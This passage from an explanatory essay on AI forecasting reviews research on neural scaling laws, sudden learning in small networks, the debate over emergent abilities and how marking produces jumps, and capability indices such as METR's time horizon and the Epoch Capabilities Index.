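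They then looked for the skills by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which parameters mattered to the smallest model's predictions. Many groups made sense, including one of places where the text continued a numerical sequence. The theory requires group sizes to fall with rank to the power −1.083, and the measured power was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The two agree within that uncertainty, but only weakly, because they imply quite different losses. With the theory's *a* of 0.083, ten times as many skills leave 83% of the reducible loss, compared with 58% for the measured *a* of 0.24.

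### Theories in which everything improves gradually

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) derives the same kind of curve without any sudden steps. It treats the data as points on a surface, or manifold, with *d* dimensions, where *d* is the number of independent ways in which examples vary. A model with *N* parameters can divide the surface into about *N* patches, each with a width proportional to N^(−1/d). If the model fits a flat piece to each patch, its error is proportional to the width squared. The loss is proportional to the error squared, and therefore to N^(−4/d). Adding parameters makes the patches smaller and the fit slightly better everywhere.

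Sharma and Kaplan confirmed the relation in artificial problems where they could control the dimension, and also tested it on image classifiers and language models. For language, Kaplan's published exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, while the corrected Hoffmann value of 0.35 implies about 11.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the theory to data and identified two regimes. If either the model or the dataset is effectively unlimited, the loss falls with the size of the other at a rate that depends on the structure of the data. If one stays fixed while the other grows very large, the loss approaches a limit, and the gap to that limit shrinks in inverse proportion to the growing quantity. If a series of increasingly large models passes from one regime to the other, its loss curve will bend, though gradually.

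| | Quantization model | Data-manifold theory |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | Smooth, because the steps are small and many | Smooth, because every part is smooth |
| A single skill | Appears at a particular size | Improves a little at every size |
| What could cause a break | Many skills arriving together, or a change in how fast their frequencies fall | A change of regime, or data whose structure looks different in finer detail |
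| Warning from smaller models | None for a skill they all lack | Visible improvement on the same skill |

Both theories predict a smooth power law, so observing one doesn't favour either. The curve may not reflect the structure of the data. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) describes a simple model whose loss falls as training time to the power −1/3, even though the data contain no power law. Adding power laws to the data left the exponent unchanged. The effect comes from the softmax, the final step that turns a network's scores into probabilities, when the right answer has nearly all the probability. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) identified at least three distinct explanations of scaling laws and called their causes poorly understood.

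The relation between exponents tests the quantization model more sharply than the shape of the curve does. The model predicts that performance improves more slowly with training time than with size, with exponents of 0.29 and 0.4 in the example above. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model usually underestimates the exponent for time. The paper proposes a "domino" model, in which a network learns skills one after another at a steady pace. This makes the two exponents equal, which seems closer to published results. In another variant, from *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), parameters and unique text jointly limit the number of skills. Repeating text adds no new rare skills, which would explain why enlarging a model helps less when text is scarce. Both variants keep the sudden steps, so the objections to the original model's exponents don't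 support the assumption that learning is gradual.

### Sudden learning in small networks

Small networks learn some things suddenly. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained many network designs on a single sparse parity task, with up to 30 bits and two to four relevant positions in their main experiments. Nearly all the designs did no better than guessing for most of training, and then their error fell rapidly to zero.

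Barak and colleagues found that the weights on the relevant positions grew throughout the plateau, and that this growth could be detected by measuring how far the weights had moved from their starting values. The network was not trying solutions at random until it hit the right one, because random search sometimes succeeds early and they saw no early successes in a million trials. For an idealised network, they proved that the error stays at or above 49% for nearly all the time before success, compared with 50% for guessing.

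Exponential growth from a tiny start is enough to produce such a plateau. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the strength of the right pattern starts at one millionth of its final value and doubles every 100 steps. It takes about 2,000 steps to reach full strength and stays below 1% for the first 1,300. In *Neural Quadratic Forms*, Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a similar mechanism in a wide range of network designs. When the initial weights are small, and under some simplifying conditions, training follows the equations that ecologists use for competing species, and patterns grow rapidly one after another. Smaller initial weights spread these bursts of growth further apart. When there are too many bursts to tell apart, they merge into a power law in training time. The paper leaves open how the final loss depends on model size.

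Grokking is a more dramatic delay, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters on half of all the division problems in arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do on a clock. It answered the training problems almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of success on the other half until 100,000 steps, and needed nearly a million to do equally well. The rise took up most of the training run, but it looks abrupt on their graph partly because the time axis is logarithmic.

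Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how such a network works. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible additions modulo 113. The trained network turned each number into a rotation around a circle, combined the rotations and used the result to find the answer, relying on five main frequencies of rotation. Knowing these frequencies let them measure progress in two new ways. To see how good the general method was by itself, they deleted everything except those frequencies from the network's output and measured the loss. To see how much the network still relied on memory, they deleted only those frequencies and measured the loss on the training examples.

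Both measures moved before the jump. The network memorised the training examples until about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through those examples). Over the next 8,000 epochs it built the general method, while its ordinary loss on new examples stayed flat. That loss fell suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay, a steady pressure towards smaller weights, removed the memorised answers. This shows that gradual progress can underlie a sudden jump, but it is of limited help to forecasters. Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to know which five frequencies to watch, and they could not predict when the jump would come.

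Grokking also depends on how researchers set up the training. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic. In Nanda's experiments, the delay between memorising and generalising vanished with enough data, but the loss on both training examples and new ones still fell sharply. Frontier models see most of their text only a few times, so the delay is probably a poor guide to them, and the sharp fall is more relevant.

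### A jump large enough to see

The clearest case in real language models involves induction heads. An attention head is a component that selects which earlier tokens to use for a prediction. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley", the head raises the probability of "Dursley" after the next "Mrs".

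For *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th, which shows how well a model uses what it has read. In a short window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, this advantage rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4. Induction heads, which copy from earlier text, formed at the same time. Copying is useful in so much text that the change made a visible bump in the total loss, the only place where the curve stopped flattening and became steeper for a while.

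Models with one layer were the exception, since an induction head needs two attention heads in successive layers. When Olsson and colleagues altered the design so that one layer was enough, one-layer models showed the same sudden improvement, and two-layer models showed it earlier. Deleting the heads from small models removed much of the advantage. For the largest models, the only evidence is that the two changes coincide, based on about 15 saved versions of each model.

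Most jumps are too small to see in the total loss. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for them by splitting the loss by example and by direction of movement in the model's weights. They grouped examples whose loss changed at the same time. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, splitting by example alone picked out the digit positions, and adding the split by direction also revealed when the model learned to carry. They found interpretable breakthroughs in English text too, during stretches where the overall loss was smooth. This supports the first half of the quantization picture in real language, though only for changes during training.

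### Jumps in training and jumps in size

Each of these jumps happened during the training of a single network. A scaling curve compares finished models of different sizes, so a jump during training may not appear on it. After induction heads form, the advantage from context stays at about 0.4 nats in models of every size with more than one layer. Large models go through this change in the first 1% or 2% of training. All the models with more than one layer have gone through it by the end, so the curve for finished models has no jump beyond the step from one layer to two.

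A sudden improvement during training shows up as a sudden improvement across model sizes when small models finish training before they reach it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a skill appears after 200 billion tokens in a model with 100 million parameters, after 100 billion tokens in a model with 1 billion parameters, and after 50 billion tokens in a model with 10 billion parameters.

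| Training text for every model | Models that end up with the skill | Where the jump in size appears |
|---|---|---|
| 300 billion tokens | All three | Nowhere |
| 150 billion tokens | 1 billion and 10 billion parameters | Between 100 million and 1 billion |
| 75 billion tokens | 10 billion parameters only | Between 1 billion and 10 billion |

The size at which the skill "emerges" therefore depends partly on the training budget. A jump in performance between model sizes also doesn't imply a jump during training, because a small model may lack the capacity for a skill that a larger one learns gradually.

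Baherwani, Chen and colleagues observed something like the middle row in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026). They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs of each that differed only in their random seed. On a task that required repeating an earlier sequence, the probability of the right token stayed tiny and then rose sharply between one saved version and the next, usually 1,000 steps apart. Larger models made this jump earlier on average. Some of the smallest never made it, while all ten runs did at 160 million and at 410 million. Copying the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after a jump into the version just before it recovered most of the improvement, so the bottleneck was evidently learning where to attend.

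The timing also varied a lot between runs of the same size, which makes scaling curves hard to interpret because most have only one run per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some runs doing well and others failing. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. If the chance of success rises from 40% to 60%, for example, the average score rises modestly, while the most likely result of a single run changes from failure to success.

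There was also a real threshold at three layers, where successful runs suddenly appeared, well before most runs succeeded. A developer who repeats small runs many times might therefore see a few early successes and get some warning of an ability that would come as a surprise if they trained only one model at each size.

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen2.5, a family of open language models. They reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, then retrained each model 80 times on news text mixed with 10% of multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test. The 0.5-billion-parameter models split into a group near 0%, which failed to answer in the required format, and a group at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter models all scored around 25% or better. The losses also formed two clusters, so the split wasn't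 caused only by marking answers right or wrong. However, resetting two parts of a trained model is only a substitute for training it from scratch, used because it takes less compute, and much of what these models relearned was how to fill in an answer.

### How far the averaging goes

A defender of gradual progress can accept all of this and reply that the jumps average out when there are enough skills. This reply is strong for the total loss. In the first table, learning the next skill removes 3.6% of the remaining loss when a model has ten skills and 0.004% when it has 10,000, and a frontier model presumably has far more. The reply also applies to any ability that draws on many skills. Michaud and colleagues expect a task to improve gradually if the skills it needs are spread widely along the list, and suddenly if it needs only one skill or several close together. Most of the tokens they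 examined improved at several sizes, and if most useful work is like that, its progress will be gradual too.

Sudden gains average into a smooth curve only if the skills arrive at different times. Michaud's team treated skills as independent but suspected that a hierarchy would be more realistic. In a hierarchy, one late prerequisite could delay many skills, which the model would then learn together. There is some evidence of such dependencies. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work in which language models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) cites a study in which mathematical skills emerged in an order resembling a school curriculum, even though the training data was in random order. But the formation of induction heads is the only such jump that Olsson and colleagues could see in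 the total loss, and it came very early. The small-model evidence therefore gives little reason to expect a sudden break in the loss of a frontier model.

Theory and experiments on small models give more reason to doubt that a smooth loss curve rules out sudden abilities. If the ability a forecaster worries about rests on a few skills, a smooth curve barely lowers the probability that it will appear suddenly, as in one case of the earlier Bayesian example. We can't use toy experiments to estimate how often dangerous abilities rest on so few skills, because researchers chose single-skill tasks for being easy to study.

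Under the quantization model, one could forecast the model size at which a particular skill will appear by estimating how often the skill would help predict the training text. With *a* at 0.083, a skill that is useful a tenth as often should appear in models about eight times as large. One could try this for four-digit addition by counting sums in the text, but it is much less clear what to count for long-range planning.

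## Task scores: abilities that appear suddenly with size

The experiments on small networks showed that a smooth loss curve can hide sudden learning. They did not show how often this happens in large language models on tasks people care about. To find out, researchers plot the share of problems a model solves, rather than its loss, against model size or training compute. On many of these graphs, the score stays near chance for several model sizes and then climbs steeply. Since 2022, researchers have argued about how much of that climb is due to changes in the models and how much to the way answers are scored.

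### The first findings

The argument began with BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks that 450 researchers contributed, intending them to be too hard for the language models of the time. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), by one of those researchers, reports that scores on tasks requiring mostly knowledge rose gradually with model size. Tasks with several steps, or with unforgiving marking, showed breakthroughs at particular sizes. The BIG-bench team measured suddenness with the formula

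(highest score − lowest score) / √(median squared change from one model size to the next),

adding a minus sign if the highest score came from a smaller model than the lowest. Suppose five models of increasing size score 2%, 3%, 2%, 4% and 60%. The range is 58 points, the median squared change is 2.5, and the result is about 37. If the scores had risen from 2% to 60% in four equal steps, the result would have been 4. The measure is sensitive to noise in the flat part of the curve, because halving those small wobbles would double the result without changing the leap.

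Google's PaLM, also from 2022, came in three sizes, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Its developers extended the trend from the two smaller models to predict the largest model's score on 150 BIG-bench tasks. The largest model beat the prediction by more than 10 percentage points on 25% of the tasks, and by more than 20 points on 15%. Those are big departures from the trend, but each trend line was based on only two scores, so a chance error in either score could create a false departure.

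Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave these leaps their usual name in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, an exam-style test, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

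Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* later collected more cases, including 67 tasks from BIG-bench and 51 from MMLU. The total exaggerates their variety, because the 51 MMLU tasks are subjects within a single multiple-choice exam. Zhao and colleagues attribute jumps on MMLU largely to models learning the answer format, since a model that can't yet reply with a valid letter fails every subject.

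The size at which an ability appears also isn't fixed. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-bench tasks on which PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Better training data may explain the difference. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) briefly continued the training of the largest PaLM with a different objective, then tested the resulting model on 21 tasks where PaLM's score had jumped only at its largest size or was still near chance. With no increase in size, the average score rose from 64.3 to 67.7, and the score on one task, which involves following directions, rose from 55.3 to 67.0.

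### How marking can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a model writes a ten-token answer and gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The whole answer is right with probability p^10. If *p* rises from 0.80 to 0.95 as models grow, the share of fully correct answers rises from about 11% to 60%, while the average number of wrong tokens falls from 2 to 0.5.

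| Chance of getting each token right | Score on 1-token answers | Score on 10-token answers | Score on 100-token answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 80% | 11% | under 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A small test makes the jump look sharper. A model with a true score of 0.3% will usually get nothing right on 100 questions, so a slow improvement from 0.01% to 0.3% as models grow looks like a flat line at zero. Multiple-choice marking can also make gradual improvement look sudden. On a question with two options, if the probability a model gives the right answer rises from 0.49 to 0.51, its mark goes from 0 to 1.

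In the first of three tests of this explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. The share of perfect answers jumped with model size, but the number of tokens they would have to change to correct the same answers fell smoothly. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. The four models available to them had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, and the large gap before the last one would make almost any rise look abrupt.

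Next, they examined published BIG-bench results. At most 5 of its 39 preferred scoring measures showed any sudden improvement, and two of them, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified by hand. That percentage would be more informative if we knew what share of all BIG-bench tasks used those two measures. They also took some multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answer. The jumps disappeared. Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image models' scores, for instance by counting a reconstructed picture as a success only if its error was below a threshold.

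However, their formula limits how sharp a jump the marking alone can produce. The loss on a token is −ln *p*, so raising *p* from 0.80 to 0.95 cuts the loss from 0.22 to 0.05 nats, a factor of 4.35. If this loss fell with compute as fast as the reducible loss on ordinary text, with the exponent of −0.18 used earlier, the change would take about 3,500 times the compute. Longer answers don't make the rise steeper on a logarithmic compute axis. The chance of getting *L* tokens right is exp(−*L* × loss), so a 100-token answer also goes from 11% to 60% over a 3,500-fold range, but in larger models. PaLM's largest model used only about nine times the compute of the middle one. If a score rises from 11% to 60% between them, all-or-nothing marking can't be the whole explanation. Either the models were improving at that task much faster than at predicting text in general, or the scores were noisy.

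### Jumps that survive smoother scoring

Wei and colleagues had already considered this objection in 2022. On six of the BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer fell as models grew, even among small models whose scores were near chance. That supports the case against emergence, but it didn't let them predict the size at which scores would rise sharply. Scores also jumped on many classification tasks, where the answers are too short for errors to compound.

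A continuous measure can also improve without the model getting better at the task. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, show this with the Brier score. For each question, the score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct values (1 for the right option and 0 for the others), so lower is better. Suppose each question has four options, which are correct equally often. A model that always puts all its probability on option A averages 1.5, and one that always gives every option 25% averages 0.75. The second score is half the first, although neither model's answers depend on the question. When Du and colleagues used continuous measures, they still saw performance turn upwards at a certain pretraining loss. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) concludes that we need to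 ask whether a measure reflects mastery of the task as well as whether it is mathematically smooth.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, denies that the jumps "evaporate" and names several tasks where it says discontinuities remain, including modular arithmetic and transliteration from the phonetic alphabet. It also questions the standard used in the BIG-bench analysis, which required the range of scores to be at least 100 times the typical change between sizes. The invented example above, a leap from 4% to 60% with a score of 37, wouldn't meet that standard. Even a rise from 0% to 100% would meet it only if the typical change between neighbouring sizes was no more than one percentage point.

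Zhao and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that some jumps are real. In their addition experiments, the split between successful and failed runs remained when they scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a continuous measure. Their retrained Qwen models showed a similar split in loss on MMLU, and a statistical test put the probability of such a pattern arising by chance at under 0.1%. The distribution of loss on ordinary training text had a single smooth peak, so models with nearly the same general loss could differ sharply in a particular ability.

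There is also a practical reply that holds whether or not the jump survives. People often need all-or-nothing success. A sum with one wrong digit is useless to an accountant, and an attacker who completes nine of the ten steps needed to break into a network hasn't broken in. If reliability per step rises smoothly from 0.80 to 0.95, the attack goes from usually failing to usually working, and defenders will care about whether the attack works. Schaeffer and colleagues have shown that someone who tracked the reliability of each step might have seen this change coming, but that doesn't make it less consequential.

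### Predicting scores from the loss

The argument for gradual progress assumes that abilities follow pretraining loss, so models with the same loss should get similar scores. They often do. In 2023, Mengzhou Xia and colleagues compared models of different sizes at various points in training and found that perplexity strongly predicted their scores on 74 BIG-bench tasks, regardless of model size. Du and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with models of up to 32 billion parameters, and proposed defining an emergent ability as one that appears only below a certain loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites later work in which the relation between loss and scores held even when the models' design or tokenizer changed, as long as the training data stayed the same.

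This supports Finnveden's method of forecasting scores from loss, but it doesn't show that progress is gradual. Two models with the same loss can have the same score even if that score rises sharply when the loss falls slightly further. For example, Du's results show a reliable relation between loss and score that includes a sudden turn.

The relation is also less dependable across tasks than these results suggest. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how many followed a simple curve,

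score = a × exp(c × x) + b,

where *x* is the model's perplexity on text held out from training. Only 18 did, or 39%. The other 28 included tasks with sudden breakthroughs, tasks on which lower perplexity went with worse scores, and tasks with a lot of noise or no trend.

The choice of held-out text affected the results too. When Lourie and colleagues measured perplexity on web text, models trained on two datasets fell on the same curve for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage. When they measured it on computer code, one dataset appeared much better. On a reading test, switching from web text to code reversed which dataset looked better. A task could also change category between studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, rose and fell in one study and improved cleanly in another that offered more answer choices.

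The 39% figure probably understates how much a careful forecaster could predict. Lourie and colleagues count every breakthrough as irregular, even if it follows an S-shaped curve that a forecaster might extrapolate. One task also seemed to have no trend in one set of models because their losses covered too narrow a range, but it showed a trend in a set with a wider range. Still, most tasks in this sample did not improve predictably with loss, so it is risky to assume that a new task will.

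### Predicting scores from compute

A study from Apple gives the best recent evidence that scores can be predictable. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, left out the loss altogether. They ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and fitted the scores on 12 popular benchmarks with

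−ln Q = A / C^α.

*Q* is the score, rescaled so that guessing counts as zero, and *C* is training compute. The equation produces an S-shaped curve with no break. Krajewski and colleagues chose it because it fitted the data, but the p^10 argument also leads to it if the loss per token follows a power law without a floor.

They fitted the equation to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations and used it to predict scores for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. The equation from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, which allows a break, had a slightly higher average error of 2.5 points. In a separate comparison, methods that first predicted a model's loss and then converted it into a score had an average error of more than 4 points, compared with 1.5 for the direct equation,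 because the errors of the two stages compounded.

These results contradict the 39% less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues kept the training recipe and data fixed, used established benchmarks, and predicted less than one order of magnitude ahead. They also left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, because those results were too erratic. They warn that extrapolation becomes reliable only beyond a certain amount of compute, which differs between tasks. The equation can therefore predict the course of a rise that has already begun, but it is little help in predicting when one will begin. When they trained on ordinary web text alone, the coding and mathematics scores stayed at chance, so the starting point depends on the data as well as on compute.

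### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast, even though the model only has to rank a few options. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the difficulty to the probabilities that models give the wrong options. Suppose a smaller model gives the right option a probability of 0.02 and the only wrong option 0.01, with the rest going to words that aren't options. A larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05. The probability of the right option has doubled, as a smooth scaling law might predict, but the larger model answers incorrectly. To forecast the score, we would also need a scaling law for each wrong option.

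They followed individual questions through each stage of scoring, using five families of models. On a set of difficult science questions, the log-probability of the right answer was strongly correlated with training compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. After they divided by the total probability of the listed options, the correlation was that strong for only about 40%, and converting the result into right or wrong weakened it further. Using the Brier score instead barely helped. So a continuous measure can be as hard to predict as a right-or-wrong score if it depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

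### Forecasting an ability before it appears

Forecasting is hardest when every available model scores near zero on a task. One approach is to use models that other people have trained. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues took the scores of many public models on standard tests and reduced them to a few underlying measures of ability. Within each family of models, these measures rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, though some families gained more from the same compute than others. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from the measures to the score on a harder task. Public models are plentiful, but developers train them on different data, some of which resembles the tests. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that training on such data makes scores look more predictable and confuses comparisons between older and newer models.

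Another approach is to fine-tune small models, which means training them further, on data from the task itself. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) did this with varying amounts of data and found that the more data they used, the smaller the models that began to succeed. By extrapolating back to no extra data, they could in some cases predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

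van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, extended this idea much further by making the problems easier. They gave the model part of a worked solution, or combined its predictions for each next token with those of a stronger model that could see the solution. Scores then rose smoothly with the amount of help, even in models that solved almost nothing unaided. Above a minimum score, they fitted the results with

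score = L + (A − L) × σ(β1 × C + β2 × H + β3),

where *C* is the logarithm of compute, *H* is the amount of help, *L* and *A* are the lower and upper limits, and σ is a standard S-shaped function. Since *C* and *H* are added together, a given amount of help is worth a fixed multiple of compute. If β2 were four times β1, for example, half a unit of help would be worth a hundredfold increase. To forecast a larger model's ordinary score, they set *H* to zero.

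They tested the method on Delphi, a series of models with 447 million to 25 billion parameters. Without help, every model trained with less than 10^22 operations scored 2% or less on GSM8K, but the largest, trained with 10^23, scored 25.9%. The method predicted that score to within 3 points using only models trained with at most 10^20 operations, a thousandth of the largest model's compute. An ordinary S-curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when the fit included models up to 10^22. Across all the model families and tests, the method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

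Performance on GSM8K was an emergent ability in these models by the usual definition, yet small models contained enough information to forecast it. Scores that stay near zero as models grow therefore don't necessarily mean that a later rise was unpredictable. However, the method needs problems with known solutions, which will be harder to find as models become more capable than the people who write the tests, and a forecaster has to know which ability to test. Delphi was also the only family in the study built as a proper scaling ladder.

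### Luck and scores that fall before they rise

Luck in individual training runs accounts for part of what looks like a jump with size. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that using only one run at most sizes raised their average forecasting error on Delphi from 3.3 points to 10.2. Zhao and colleagues trained networks on a counting task, using 250 random seeds at each size. With the same data and training settings, they could pick one seed whose scores jumped with size and another whose scores rose almost in a straight line. When they trained networks to turn English statements into questions, those with three layers scored around 70%. With six layers, most runs scored 100% on new sentences and some scored 0%, depending on which of two grammatical rules the network had learned.

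On some tasks, larger models do worse, which researchers call inverse scaling. In an early example described by Wei and colleagues, larger GPT-3 models repeated more falsehoods on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. A public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, later collected 11 such tasks. In one, models had to repeat famous quotations in which a word had been changed, and larger models were more likely to restore the original word.

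Extrapolating those declines would have given wrong predictions for most of the tasks. When Google researchers tried the 11 tasks on PaLM, which was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest, only four still got steadily worse with size. Six were U-shaped, with scores that fell and then recovered. The researchers suggested that each of these tasks contains an easier task that distracts from the real one. In their explanation, small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the easier one, and large models can ignore the distraction and do the real one. Asking models to reason step by step also removed much of the decline.

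The average score can fall and then rise as models grow, even if successful runs score higher at each size. In an invented example, the share of runs that succeed goes from 50% to 30% to 70%, while the successful runs score 80%, 85% and 90% and the rest score zero. The average then goes from 40% to 26% to 63%. Zhao and colleagues saw this pattern in the counting task. A dip in a single series of models may therefore reflect a change in the odds of learning a skill, which repeated runs would reveal.

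### How far a jump should move a forecast

With enough tasks, some jumps will appear even if progress is gradual. If each of 150 tasks had a 1% chance of showing a jump because of noise or the way answers are scored, the probability of at least one would be 78%. In terms of the earlier Bayesian example, a jump on at least one task is almost as likely if progress is gradual as if it is sudden, so it should barely change a forecaster's estimate. A jump is much stronger evidence if the forecaster named the task in advance, if the jump recurs in several training runs, and if it persists under a continuous measure that also reflects real mastery.

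A real jump between model sizes also takes calendar time. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as in the earlier example, developers need about ten months to cover the ninefold gap between PaLM's two larger models. An ability that went from absent to reliable across that gap would arrive in less than a year. That is sudden for anyone who has to prepare for it, but far below AI Impacts' threshold for a discontinuity.

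Task scores are the strongest evidence against the premise that a small improvement in loss brings a small improvement in what a model can do. The premise fails for individual tasks often enough that a smooth loss curve doesn't rule out a sudden ability. But jumps in task scores aren't evidence of a break in the loss curve, and a forecaster who treats them as if they were will count the same jump twice.

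A flat score can be as misleading as a jump. Given one example of the task, GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was at fault, and suggested building a model of similar size that processes text in both directions. According to Wei and colleagues, PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without any such change. A forecaster who extended the flat line in 2020 would have concluded that greater size alone could not give a model this skill.

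## Capability scores of released models over time

Scores on a single task can stay near zero for years and then jump, so they are a poor guide to general progress. To track AI over several years, researchers combine each model's results on many tasks into one number and plot it against the model's release date. The best-known series, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), have both risen faster since about 2024.

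Both are trends over calendar time, so they can steepen without any change in the scaling curve. They also measure finished models, after all the later stages of training. OpenAI's pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as thezvi points out, although GPT-5.2 is far more capable. A break in capability scores can therefore occur without a break in the loss.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

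METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates each task by how long it takes a person. Early in 2026 its collection had about 230 tasks, most of them in software, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours. METR (2026) published an account of the calculation by Alexander Barry. A model typically attempts each task eight times, and every attempt either passes or fails. METR then finds the curve

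p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

that best matches the results, where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. The model's 50% time horizon is *h*, because *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. The constant β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of three hours if β is 1, but only about 71 minutes if β is 0.6.

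METR (2026) also published a warning from Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original time-horizon paper, that the figure measures human labour, not how long a model can work by itself. A model may take only minutes to finish a task that takes a person four hours.

### Why a trend looks straight

ECI combines scores from many benchmarks with item response theory, a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematics tests. The chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

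σ(a_j × (θ_i − b_j)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A program estimates all three together. Epoch AI then rescales the abilities to make them comparable with ECI, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

On such a scale, a gain of a fixed number of points multiplies a model's odds of answering any one question correctly by a fixed factor. This unit is convenient, but the test results don't require it. An analyst could stretch the upper end of the scale and adjust the formula to compensate, which would turn a straight trend into a curve without changing any predicted score.

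Time horizons have a natural unit, but they form a straight line only on a logarithmic axis, and even there the shape of the trend depends on which underlying quantity improves steadily. As an invented example, suppose a model has a constant chance of failing in each hour of a task, and developers lower this chance by three percentage points a year.

| Year | Chance of failure per hour | 50% time horizon | Growth since the year before |
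|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 6.6 hours | |
| 1 | 7% | 9.6 hours | 1.5-fold |
| 2 | 4% | 17 hours | 1.8-fold |
| 3 | 1% | 69 hours | 4.1-fold |

This trend bends upwards more and more steeply on a logarithmic axis, even though reliability improves by the same amount each year. If the chance of failure halved every year instead, the line would be almost straight. Someone who sees a break in the time horizon should therefore check whether it also appears in other units.

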